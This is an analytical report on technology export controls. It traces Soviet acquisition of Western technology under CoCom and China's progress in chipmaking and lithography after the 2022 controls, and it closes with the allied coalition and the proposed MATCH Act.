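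In July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew all its advisers and technicians from China. Losing Soviet supplies seems to have hurt China at least as much as losing its earlier suppliers had. China's total trade fell by 37 per cent, from $4.3 billion in 1959 to $2.7 billion in 1962, although the Great Leap Forward was also to blame. By then most CoCom members had dropped the extra controls on China, so it could turn back to them. Its trade with Japan grew from $4.4 million in 1952 to $454 million in 1965, although a political quarrel interrupted it for several years. The Soviet share of China's trade had fallen to about 1 per cent by 1970.

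### How the Soviet Union got Western technology

The Soviet Union had no ally more advanced than itself, so it built an organisation to buy, collect and steal the technology it lacked. In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up Directorate T for this purpose. By the early 1980s the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. These figures are from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which describes two separate acquisition programmes.

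The first served weapons designers, who mostly wanted single examples to study. The process worked roughly like this:

1. A design bureau in one of 12 defence industries asked for a particular machine, sample or document.
2. The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, decided whether to approve the request, gave it a priority and set a maximum price.
3. The VPK assigned the request to one or more collectors, such as the KGB, military intelligence, an Eastern European intelligence service or the trade ministry.
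4. The ministries that received the material reported how useful it had been, and the VPK sent a yearly summary to the Soviet leadership.

One request from the early 1980s was for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained it, and Soviet engineers copied the design, which by their estimate saved several hundred person-years of work.

Between 1976 and 1980 the programme collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Military projects used about half the equipment and a fifth of the documents. About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and many came from technical conferences and public databases.

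The second programme bought production machinery, usually by breaking export controls. Soviet agents set up companies in the West to order the machines, then had them shipped through other countries to hide their destination. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had obtained more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from acquired Western technology in the early 1980s. An acquisition could shorten a project by up to five years if it came early, and by up to two years if the project was already well advanced. But new weapons still took about as long to enter service, so Soviet designers seem to have used the technology to build better weapons rather than finish them sooner.

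These numbers come from Soviet records that American and allied governments had obtained, some of them from a source inside Directorate T code-named Farewell. They may be exaggerated, because Soviet managers had an interest in overstating how much their acquisitions saved, and the American officials who published the figures were trying to persuade Congress, industry and the allies to tighten controls. Even on the Soviet figures, the programme was expensive. The VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, or about 2.5 billion over five years, while the reported savings in research costs from 1976 to 1980 were at least 1.4 billion. However, the VPK may not have spent all the money, and the savings cover only part of what it acquired.

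Some of the stolen technology may have harmed the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno note that the Farewell papers showed Washington what Soviet collectors were looking for, so it could supply them with sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies based their main family of large computers, called Ryad, on two series from the American company IBM. They began work in 1969, five years after IBM announced the first series, the System/360.

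| IBM series | Announced | Ryad copy | First copies produced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | April 1964 | First series | About 1972 | About 8 years |
| System/370 | June 1970 | Second series | Late 1970s | About 7–9 years |

By the time the first copies left the factory, IBM was already selling its next series. Copying limited how far the Soviet bloc fell behind IBM but did little to bring it closer. The copying itself took only about three years of the eight-year gap, and the other five had passed before the project began.

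Copying still had advantages. Engineers knew the design worked, and users could run programs written for IBM machines. The CIA's 1982 report concluded that this saved the Soviet bloc considerable time and manpower. But copying also committed Soviet collectors to following IBM, because every new machine needed more IBM software and documents. In the mid-1970s the radio industry ministry asked the KGB for technical papers, dated 1974 or later, on three models of the System/370.

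Soviet engineers also copied chips, including Intel's 8080A microprocessor. Their version had a similar part number, KR580IK80A. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then learn how to manufacture the chip. It predicted that the Soviet Union would therefore fall further behind in microelectronics. If so, Western technical progress was restoring some of the delay that the acquisition programmes had removed.

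### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

In April 1982 the CIA report named submarine quieting as a likely target for Soviet collectors. About five years later, the public learned that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules by helping the Soviet Union make quieter propellers.

Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, also in breach of CoCom's rules. France later defended the sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the permitted limit, that the sales dated from a time of détente, and that CoCom did not work very well. The French breach was fairly small, but it helped to cause Toshiba Machine's much more serious one.

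Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the Capitol steps. A 1988 trade law banned Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling anything in the United States for three years, and barred both of them and the whole Toshiba Corporation from US government contracts for the same period. Marks notes that the law also let the Attorney General sue foreign violators for the cost of restoring America's military position. But it limited other American export controls more closely to goods with military uses, so the scandal increased the penalties for breaking the rules without stopping the general relaxation of export controls.

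The estimate that the sale could cost the United States $8 billion probably overstates the effect of these machines. Soviet military intelligence also obtained Western instruments for analysing underwater sound, which helped engineers find and reduce submarine noise. The propellers mattered, but they are unlikely to have made the submarines hard to find on their own.

### How much delay did CoCom cause?

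Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno cite the estimate but describe no calculation behind it, so it is best treated as the judgement of an experienced official with some interest in the policy's success. His estimate covers the whole lead, so the controls could have added at most five years unless the Soviet Union would otherwise have overtaken the United States.

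After a long study of how Soviet industry acquired and used Western technology, the economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. He thought it had helped to delay Soviet progress but did not estimate by how many years.

In 1982 CIA analysts examined what microelectronics equipment the Soviet Union had obtained. They grouped it by the four stages of making a chip: preparing the wafer, making the masks that carry the circuit patterns, building the circuits, and assembling and testing the finished chip. They found hundreds of machines, enough to supply all the high-quality chips that the Soviet military needed, or half of what the whole country needed. They concluded that the Soviet Union could not have reached its level in microelectronics at the time without Western technology. Lind and Mastanduno summarise the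 finding as showing that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

This is good evidence that the Soviet Union benefited when embargoed goods got through. It is weaker evidence of what the embargo achieved when it kept goods out, and the estimate of 100 per cent assumes that Soviet factories could have combined all this equipment and run it properly.

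Estimates of the American lead also differ widely.

| Estimate | Field | American or Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| US intelligence, 1983 | Technology for future weapons, on average | About 5 years |
| US intelligence, 1983 | Some areas of computing | Up to 15 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |

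The 1983 figures are from an intelligence estimate, released as the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. Mountain's figure is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's. If the lead in microelectronics shrank steadily between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, it would still have been eight to ten years in 1978. The two estimates may cover different things, such as the electronics in weapons and the equipment in factories, or one may be badly wrong. The fall from 10–12 years to 4–6 is more useful than any single figure because it comes from one source, but it too depends on officials who were arguing for stricter controls.

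### Was it the embargo or the Soviet economy?

Lind and Mastanduno think Soviet inefficiency held the country back more than CoCom did. Managers earned rewards by meeting production quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss one. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found the same problem in the computer industry, where factories often put quantity ahead of quality. Separate institutes designed the machines, and the factory sometimes could not build a design without changes.

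The chemical industry provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. Soviet chemical firms imported a great deal of Western equipment, but Hanson found that they remained dependent on foreign suppliers. When a British supplier's manual said to open a valve, Soviet managers at one plant insisted it say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. An industry that struggled this much with technology it could buy openly would probably have lagged even without an embargo.

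Military microelectronics is harder to explain this way. The lead shrank by about half in the decade when the Soviet Union was acquiring large amounts of banned equipment, so lack of access had apparently been holding back Soviet progress. Defence factories also had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, which made them better than civilian firms at using what they received. The reasoning about access could be circular, though, if American analysts estimated Soviet progress partly from the number of machines they knew had arrived.

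The two explanations can both be true. A factory that has difficulty copying a machine suffers more when it can't buy a second one or call in the supplier's engineers. American officials disagreed about whether it was more important to withhold machines or know-how. In 1976 a Defense Department panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the real danger was the transfer of know-how, and the department began listing critical technologies on that basis. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the Soviet Union got more immediate value from the machines.

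A fair test would compare Soviet performance in technologies that CoCom banned with performance in equally difficult ones that it left alone. As an invented example, suppose Soviet factories were eight years behind in the uncontrolled technologies and 11 years behind in the banned ones. The Soviet economy would then explain about eight years of the lag and the embargo about three. Nobody appears to have made this comparison systematically, and it would have to allow for CoCom's choice to ban technologies in which the West was already far ahead.

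The VPK's own records might allow a better comparison. Collectors satisfied only about a third of its requests each year, wholly or in part, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense took as a strong sign that Western controls and security were having some effect. Researchers could judge how much the embargo mattered by checking whether projects that didn't receive the equipment they had asked for finished years later than similar projects that did, or at about the same time. They would have to compare requests of equal priority, because the VPK presumably tried hardest to satisfy the most important ones. Factory records would also help by showing whether production of usable chips rose soon after the banned machines arrived or whether the machines stood idle.

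## How quickly has China adapted to the chip-equipment controls?

China adapted quickly where it could use foreign machines it already owned, and much more slowly where it had to build its own. Huawei, the phone and chip company, was selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip within 11 months of the October 2022 rules. The first Chinese-made immersion DUV machines reached chip factories about 46 months after the rules and still need testing. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it is probably years from making chips for sale.

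These dates describe different levels of success. A first sample shows only that a machine or chip can work. Volume production also requires an acceptable yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Independence also requires production to continue even if foreign companies stop supplying parts, materials and repairs.

### Stockpiling

China's fastest response was to buy more foreign equipment. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. Buyers there spent about $30 billion more in 2023 and 2024 than they would have at the 2022 rate.

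Only part of the extra spending was stockpiling, because Chinese companies were also building factories for older types of chip, which the rules mostly did not restrict. But buyers had good reason to buy equipment before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect.

China's buying has since slowed, at least from ASML. China accounted for more than a third of the company's sales in 2024 but only about 16 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Chinese factories were probably still installing machines they had bought earlier, while ASML's sales to other customers grew with demand for AI chips. Chinese competition can hardly explain the drop, since Chinese firms had delivered almost no comparable machines by then.

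Stockpiling gave Chinese factories proven machines at once, but it did not make them independent. The machines still need foreign spare parts and maintenance.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis was reporting shipments in mid-2022, according to its later article *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). SMIC developed the process, which it called N+1, in response to earlier restrictions, since the Dutch government had already been withholding EUV machines for about three years.

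The next version, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip at the end of August 2023, 11 months after the October 2022 controls and days before the Dutch rule took effect. But Huawei had been looking for a new manufacturer for almost three years, since American controls cut it off in late 2020 from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7 process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

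SMIC's third version, N+3, is in the Kirin 9030. One of the phones SemiAnalysis took apart contained a memory package dated the 45th week of 2025, so the phone left the factory at least 37 months after the American rules. SemiAnalysis photographed cross-sections of the chip under an electron microscope and estimated how tightly SMIC can pack transistors.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Uses EUV |
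|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 million | No |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 million | Yes |
| SMIC "N+4", a possible next step | 137.8 million (estimate) | No |

TSMC began mass-producing N7 in 2018 and N6 around the end of 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind with both N+2 and N+3. The true gap is wider, because TSMC was already making denser 5-nanometre chips when it introduced N6. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3 was well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

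SMIC gets this density through a form of multiple patterning that needs fewer exposures than the usual kind. The factory prints guide lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the guides, leaving two thinner lines for each guide. Repeating the process turns the two lines into four. In N+3, SMIC appears to start with guides 128 nanometres apart and end with transistor parts 32 nanometres apart, much closer than an immersion machine could print directly. Deposition and etching machines do the extra work, so a factory without EUV needs more of both.

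The method makes chips harder to manufacture. Tom's Hardware explains that each extra patterning step adds small alignment errors, and that yield in a chip's wiring layers can collapse once those errors exceed what the design allows. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. The phones on sale prove that SMIC can make N+3 chips in volume, but they don't show that its yields are high, because a company with no other supplier might accept a yield too low to be viable for TSMC.

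The finished chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, also trails its competitors, performing like the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest processor core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work using one watt, or about 5.4 times as much work for the same energy. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process.

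Huawei has made more progress with design software. US blacklisting stops it from using the leading American programs for laying out chips, yet it has designed several generations of phone chips with Chinese tools. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, reportedly on government orders. Controls aimed at SMIC alone will therefore matter less over time.

SMIC must have used foreign lithography machines to print both its N+2 and N+3 chips, because no Chinese immersion machine was in production when those chips appeared.

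### Chinese machines

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), they were selling more of this equipment in 2026 than the American company KLA. KLA is easy to outsell here because it mainly sells inspection machines, so a comparison with Applied Materials or Lam Research, the American leaders in deposition and etching, would be more informative. Still, the Chinese firms have customers and regular production, and the withdrawal of foreign suppliers has left them a large market.

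Lithography has been much harder. A start-up called Yuliangsheng began testing an immersion DUV prototype in 2025, 27 to 38 months after the American rules. Engineers from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment then joined Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, which two state-owned shareholders had set up in August 2023 with seven billion yuan (about $1 billion). By the end of July 2026, Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and factories were starting to test them for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

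ASML makes about 130 such machines a year. Aishengna reportedly plans to make about 20 in 2027, although news reports described its work as mass production. If it met that target and then doubled its output every year, it would pass ASML's current figure in 2030, but nothing yet suggests that it can grow so fast. The source who described the programme to Reuters said the machines needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that a few machines are little evidence of speed, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers.

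An earlier Chinese announcement gives reason for doubt. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, had never heard of a factory mass-producing chips with the 193-nanometre machine that China announced a few years earlier (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the first deliveries as an embarrassment for that forecast. Five machines are nowhere near commercial scale, so they do not refute the forecast, but they do make the early 2030s look more plausible than before.

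Even the new machines may depend on German parts. Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. It is unclear how the lenses reached China or whether Aishengna's machines also use them, though the two companies share an address and engineers. If Aishengna's machines do use them, the supply of lenses could limit production more than the number of engineers or factories.

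Chinese factories also need foreign chemicals. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Factories can't stockpile the coating for long, because it deteriorates within months. Even a factory full of Chinese machines would therefore be vulnerable to a Japanese ban on sales of the coating.

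### The EUV machine

In December 2025, 38 months after the American rules, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that work on Chinese EUV lithography was under way, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The prototype has not led to any known chip production.

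Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, made a more detailed announcement the same month. It showed a prototype EUV light source that it said contained 90 per cent Chinese parts and could be in mass production in three to five years. The source produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while commercial EUV machines need at least 250.

Power matters because each wafer has to absorb a certain amount of light. Ignoring the time spent moving wafers, a machine that exposed 150 an hour with 250 watts would manage nine with 15 watts:

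150 × 15 / 250 = 9

Langdao Silex would also need to keep the source stable for months at a time. Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely smooth mirrors and a system for moving wafers with great precision. Experts cited by Jo doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. They think such announcements are partly meant to attract state funding and to persuade Western governments that controls are pointless.

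On the company's own timetable, the light source would be ready between late 2029 and late 2031. That would be seven to nine years after the October 2022 rules, or 10 to 12 years after ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to China expired in June 2019. June 2019 is the better starting point for EUV, since the October 2022 rules did little to change China's access to these machines. More than seven years after the licence expired, Chinese factories still don't have one.

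| Product | First sample, in months from October 2022 | Volume production by late 2026 | Known or reported foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 chips | 11, already on sale | Yes, yield unpublished | Foreign lithography machines |
| N+3 chips | About 37, already on sale | Yes, yield unpublished | Foreign lithography machines |
| Etching and deposition machines | Before the rules | Yes | Unclear |
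| Immersion DUV machines | 27–38 | Five machines, about 20 planned for 2027 | German lenses, imported coating |
| EUV machine | 38 or earlier | None | Unclear |

### What still limits Chinese AI chips

Progress in phone chips is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make. An AI processor is much larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and each one is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is:

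Yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of the chip. The Kirin 9030 covers about 1.4 square centimetres, while a large AI chip can cover about six. Suppose SMIC's process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an invented figure.

| Chip | Area | Chips per wafer | Yield | Working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1.4 cm² | 505 | 76% | About 380 |
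| AI | 6 cm² | 118 | 30% | About 35 |

These figures exclude waste at the edge of the wafer. Manufacturers can also use some faulty AI chips by switching off the damaged parts. Even so, a factory that easily supplies a phone company might produce few AI processors.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that manufacturing capacity is currently a tighter limit than chip design. Huawei has to share that capacity with other Chinese AI chip designers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions of more powerful chips a year. Huawei's output has probably grown since then, but the company does not publish it.

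Huawei's plans are easier to find than its production figures. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned. Huawei also hopes to make up for SMIC's older process by stacking layers of circuitry. Counting the transistors in all layers of a stack, Ahmad and Wagner compared Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million per square millimetre with the roughly 460 million expected in an AMD chip due in 2026.

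Memory is another constraint. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. In September 2026 the Chinese company CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, but the two products it unveiled were LPDDR5X chips, which are used in phones and laptops. Some of the Huawei phones that SemiAnalysis took apart contained CXMT memory and others contained Samsung's. Making phone memory is a useful step, but it does not show that CXMT can supply high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's AI chips.

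SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 per cent coming from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the strong quarter to demand for power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers. Factories mostly make these with older processes, so the record revenue is weak evidence of how many 7-nanometre chips SMIC produces.

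Foreign chips have filled much of the gap. Chinese companies have bought weaker Nvidia chips legally and rented better ones in data centres abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is about 70 per cent of the most that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

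China's leading AI laboratories still want foreign chips. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to train its next model, Kimi K4 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced American chips abroad. It requires licences when chips in overseas data centres would give these companies large amounts of computing power. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects to put out a major release every year or longer instead of every six months, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, but it also has reason to reassure investors. Its estimate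 suggests that it does not expect Chinese chips to replace the lost computing power quickly.

### Did the controls speed up China's own industry?

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in January 2023 that if China could not buy advanced machines, it would develop them itself. He had a reason to say this, because tighter controls would have reduced ASML's sales, but economic theory partly supports the warning. In models of directed technical change, companies do more research on a product when its market is larger or its price is higher. A ban on foreign machines gives Chinese toolmakers a larger market and lets them charge higher prices.

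An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose Chinese factories spend $10 billion a year on a type of machine, and a Chinese toolmaker that develops one successfully could win 5 per cent of the market from ASML. With a 40 per cent chance of success, its expected sales are $200 million. A ban removes ASML but also cuts the Chinese firm off from foreign parts, which lowers its chance of success to 10 per cent. Its expected sales are now $1 billion, because it could win the whole market:

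Before the ban: 40% × 5% × $10 billion = $200 million

After the ban: 10% × 100% × $10 billion = $1 billion

The firm would then try much harder, even though it was more likely to fail. But the models assume that companies respond to profit. If the Chinese government was already paying for as much research as its engineers could do, a ban would lead to little extra research.

The government's effort began well before 2022. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was founded in 2002, and a 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for producing more chips at home. SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips also preceded the October 2022 rules. The controls therefore don't explain all of China's progress since then. However, some of the progress before October 2022 may have been a response to earlier American and Dutch restrictions.

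The controls probably changed the behaviour of chip factories more than toolmakers' behaviour. A factory has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine while it can buy a reliable one from ASML, since a fault can ruin expensive wafers. But toolmakers need factories to test their machines and report faults. Huawei now invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, described Huawei's role as "project management". China had ambition and several suppliers before 2022, but no company with Huawei's money and influence was connecting those suppliers with customers. Aishengna was created ten months after the American rules, and that timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

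One way to test the claim would be to compare types of machine that the controls covered with similar types that they did not. Researchers would measure what share of Chinese factories' purchases came from Chinese suppliers before and after October 2022. These figures are invented:

| Type of machine | Chinese share, 2022 | Chinese share, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
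| Uncontrolled | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The controls would then account for about 10 of the 20 points, if the two shares had been growing at the same pace before 2022. This comparison could still understate the effect, because factories may buy Chinese versions of uncontrolled machines for fear of future bans. Comparing SMIC's own factories would also help, because the October 2022 rules stopped only its advanced factories from buying American general-purpose tools. If those factories switched to Chinese tools much faster than SMIC's older ones, the rules would be the most likely reason.

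Controls can speed up Chinese toolmaking while delaying Chinese chipmaking. Suppose the controls lead China to build a good immersion machine in 2031 instead of 2036. Until 2031, Chinese factories would have too few good machines, whereas without the controls they could have bought ASML's best immersion machines throughout. After 2031, the coalition would lose its leverage and its companies might lose the Chinese market for good. Whether the controls are worth these losses depends on how much the coalition gains from the delay.

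Some Chinese observers quoted in the Global Times call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whatever Washington does next. They may be right about etching machines and simple chips, where Chinese products already sell well. The claim is premature for lithography, since Chinese factories would probably still choose ASML's machines if they could get them.

### Delay in chips and delay in AI

Chinese chipmaking is about five years behind TSMC by the most favourable comparison, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the lag could be up to nine months. The equipment controls have therefore delayed Chinese AI much less than the gap in chipmaking might suggest.

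One reason is that a laboratory can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and more difficult engineering, and chip quality still matters. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that American controls left a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips, which a recent loosening of the rules could reduce to 3.54-fold. It also finds that Nvidia's chips double in speed every 1.43 years for a type of arithmetic common in AI. At that pace, the larger gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the smaller one about two and a half.

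Total computing matters even more than the speed of each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if nothing else differed, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's computing would be one year behind, and one with a tenth would be about 20 months behind. Chinese laboratories' actual lag has been shorter, which implies that they have had access to much foreign computing or have used what they had more efficiently.

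Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This can save much of the cost of developing the same abilities independently, but American companies have become better at preventing it. Z.AI, another leading Chinese laboratory, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, according to one person quoted by The Business Times. The person said the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI released a smaller model that month and says a new design lets that model match others about three to four times its size.

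The delay in chipmaking would matter much more for AI if Chinese laboratories had to rely on Chinese chips. Moonshot's estimate gives a rough idea of the effect. If the interval between major releases grows from six months to 12 and each release brings the same amount of progress as before, Moonshot would progress at half its earlier pace and fall another six months behind that pace each year. The loss would be smaller if each release brought more progress, and larger if the interval exceeded a year.

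The rental rule could therefore help researchers estimate how much the equipment controls can delay AI progress. If Chinese models fall steadily further behind in 2027 as overseas computing disappears, the shortage of domestic chips will be a likely cause. But American companies are also restricting distillation, so researchers would have to separate the two effects. They could start by checking whether laboratories that rented the most computing abroad slow down more than those that rented little.

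## Is the chip-equipment coalition holding together?

As of early December 2026, the coalition still has all three members, and the Netherlands and Japan have both kept and added to their 2023 controls. But the members disagree sharply about how much further to go. American officials were already urging the Dutch in April 2024 to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, and 32 months later the members still have no common rule on servicing. The US Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, which would apply American controls to Dutch and Japanese firms if their governments did not match US restrictions within 150 days. The Dutch government is openly trying to stop the bill.

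### How the controls grew

The United States widened its rules first, in October 2023, by adding several dozen technologies and materials for making advanced chips. It also cut the threshold for American content in advanced lithography machines to zero, as Lind and Mastanduno explain, so a single American part could bring a foreign machine under US licensing. ASML's EUV machine had apparently escaped licensing under the old 25 per cent threshold. The new rule covered two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, that the Dutch had left uncontrolled.

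On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would itself require export licenses for those two models. ASML said it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch list became longer, but ASML had already needed American permission for some of these sales, so the main change was which government decided. In January 2025 the Dutch also announced controls on some measuring and inspection equipment. Japan had announced in April 2024 that it would require export licenses for four more kinds of technology, including quantum computers and electron microscopes for examining chips.

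| Dutch measure | Announced | In force | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls on immersion DUV machines | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 177 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 |
| Measuring and inspection equipment | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 76 |

Once the Netherlands had a national list, ministers could extend it overnight. Any delay in matching American rules is therefore more likely to come from disagreement than from legal procedure.

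In December 2024 the United States added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, some software tools and high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment made abroad. The extension covered equipment shipped from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, but exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

Washington had used a similar exemption to reward partners that controlled their own exports to Russia. The chip exemption avoided a confrontation with the two most important partners but did not require them to copy the new American list. So ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell some Chinese factories equipment that American companies could not.

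### Washington loosens its own chip rules

While the equipment controls grew, the United States began to bargain with its controls on AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. By August it was again allowing sales of the H20 and American chip-design software to China, reportedly in exchange for China making it easier to export critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such bargaining undermines the aim of weakening China's military.

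In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Washington was still judging H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped selling them. The rule of 19 November 2026 on renting chips abroad tightened policy.

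These decisions make it harder to ask allies for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, though none of them relaxed the existing controls. A Dutch minister can point out that Washington wants ASML to give up repairs in China while letting Nvidia apply to sell chips there. American grain sales to the Soviet Union caused a similar problem during the pipeline dispute of 1982.

### What the MATCH Act would require

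Members of both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Its Senate sponsors want to stop China from buying "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself, whether from the United States or its partners, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). As introduced, the act works in four steps, with each deadline counted from the day it becomes law:

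1. Within 60 days, US agencies list the equipment and Chinese factories that the act covers.
2. American diplomats immediately start asking the allies for matching controls, and officials brief Congress on the results within 90 days.
3. By day 150, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier country has matched the controls or name those that have not.
4. For each country they name, the agencies extend US controls to its equipment and components, and to the servicing of machines in the listed factories.

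The agencies could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agreed and the agencies showed that an ally was already taking concrete steps. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The Netherlands and Japan took 217 days to turn their January 2023 understanding into rules, which is longer than the original limit of 150 days but within the extended limit of 240.

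To match the act, the Netherlands would have to control all immersion DUV machines, including those its current rule exempts based on how accurately they align one pattern with another. Dutch officials would also have to refuse sales to anyone in China, except to existing factories owned by foreign companies.

The act would also close the gap between American rules, which depend on what a factory makes, and allied rules, which mostly don't. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the act would directly restrict five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC, Huawei and Hua Hong. The restrictions would apply even to their factories for older chips. The act would cover Chinese toolmakers too, making it harder for them to buy foreign parts for machines meant to replace ASML's.

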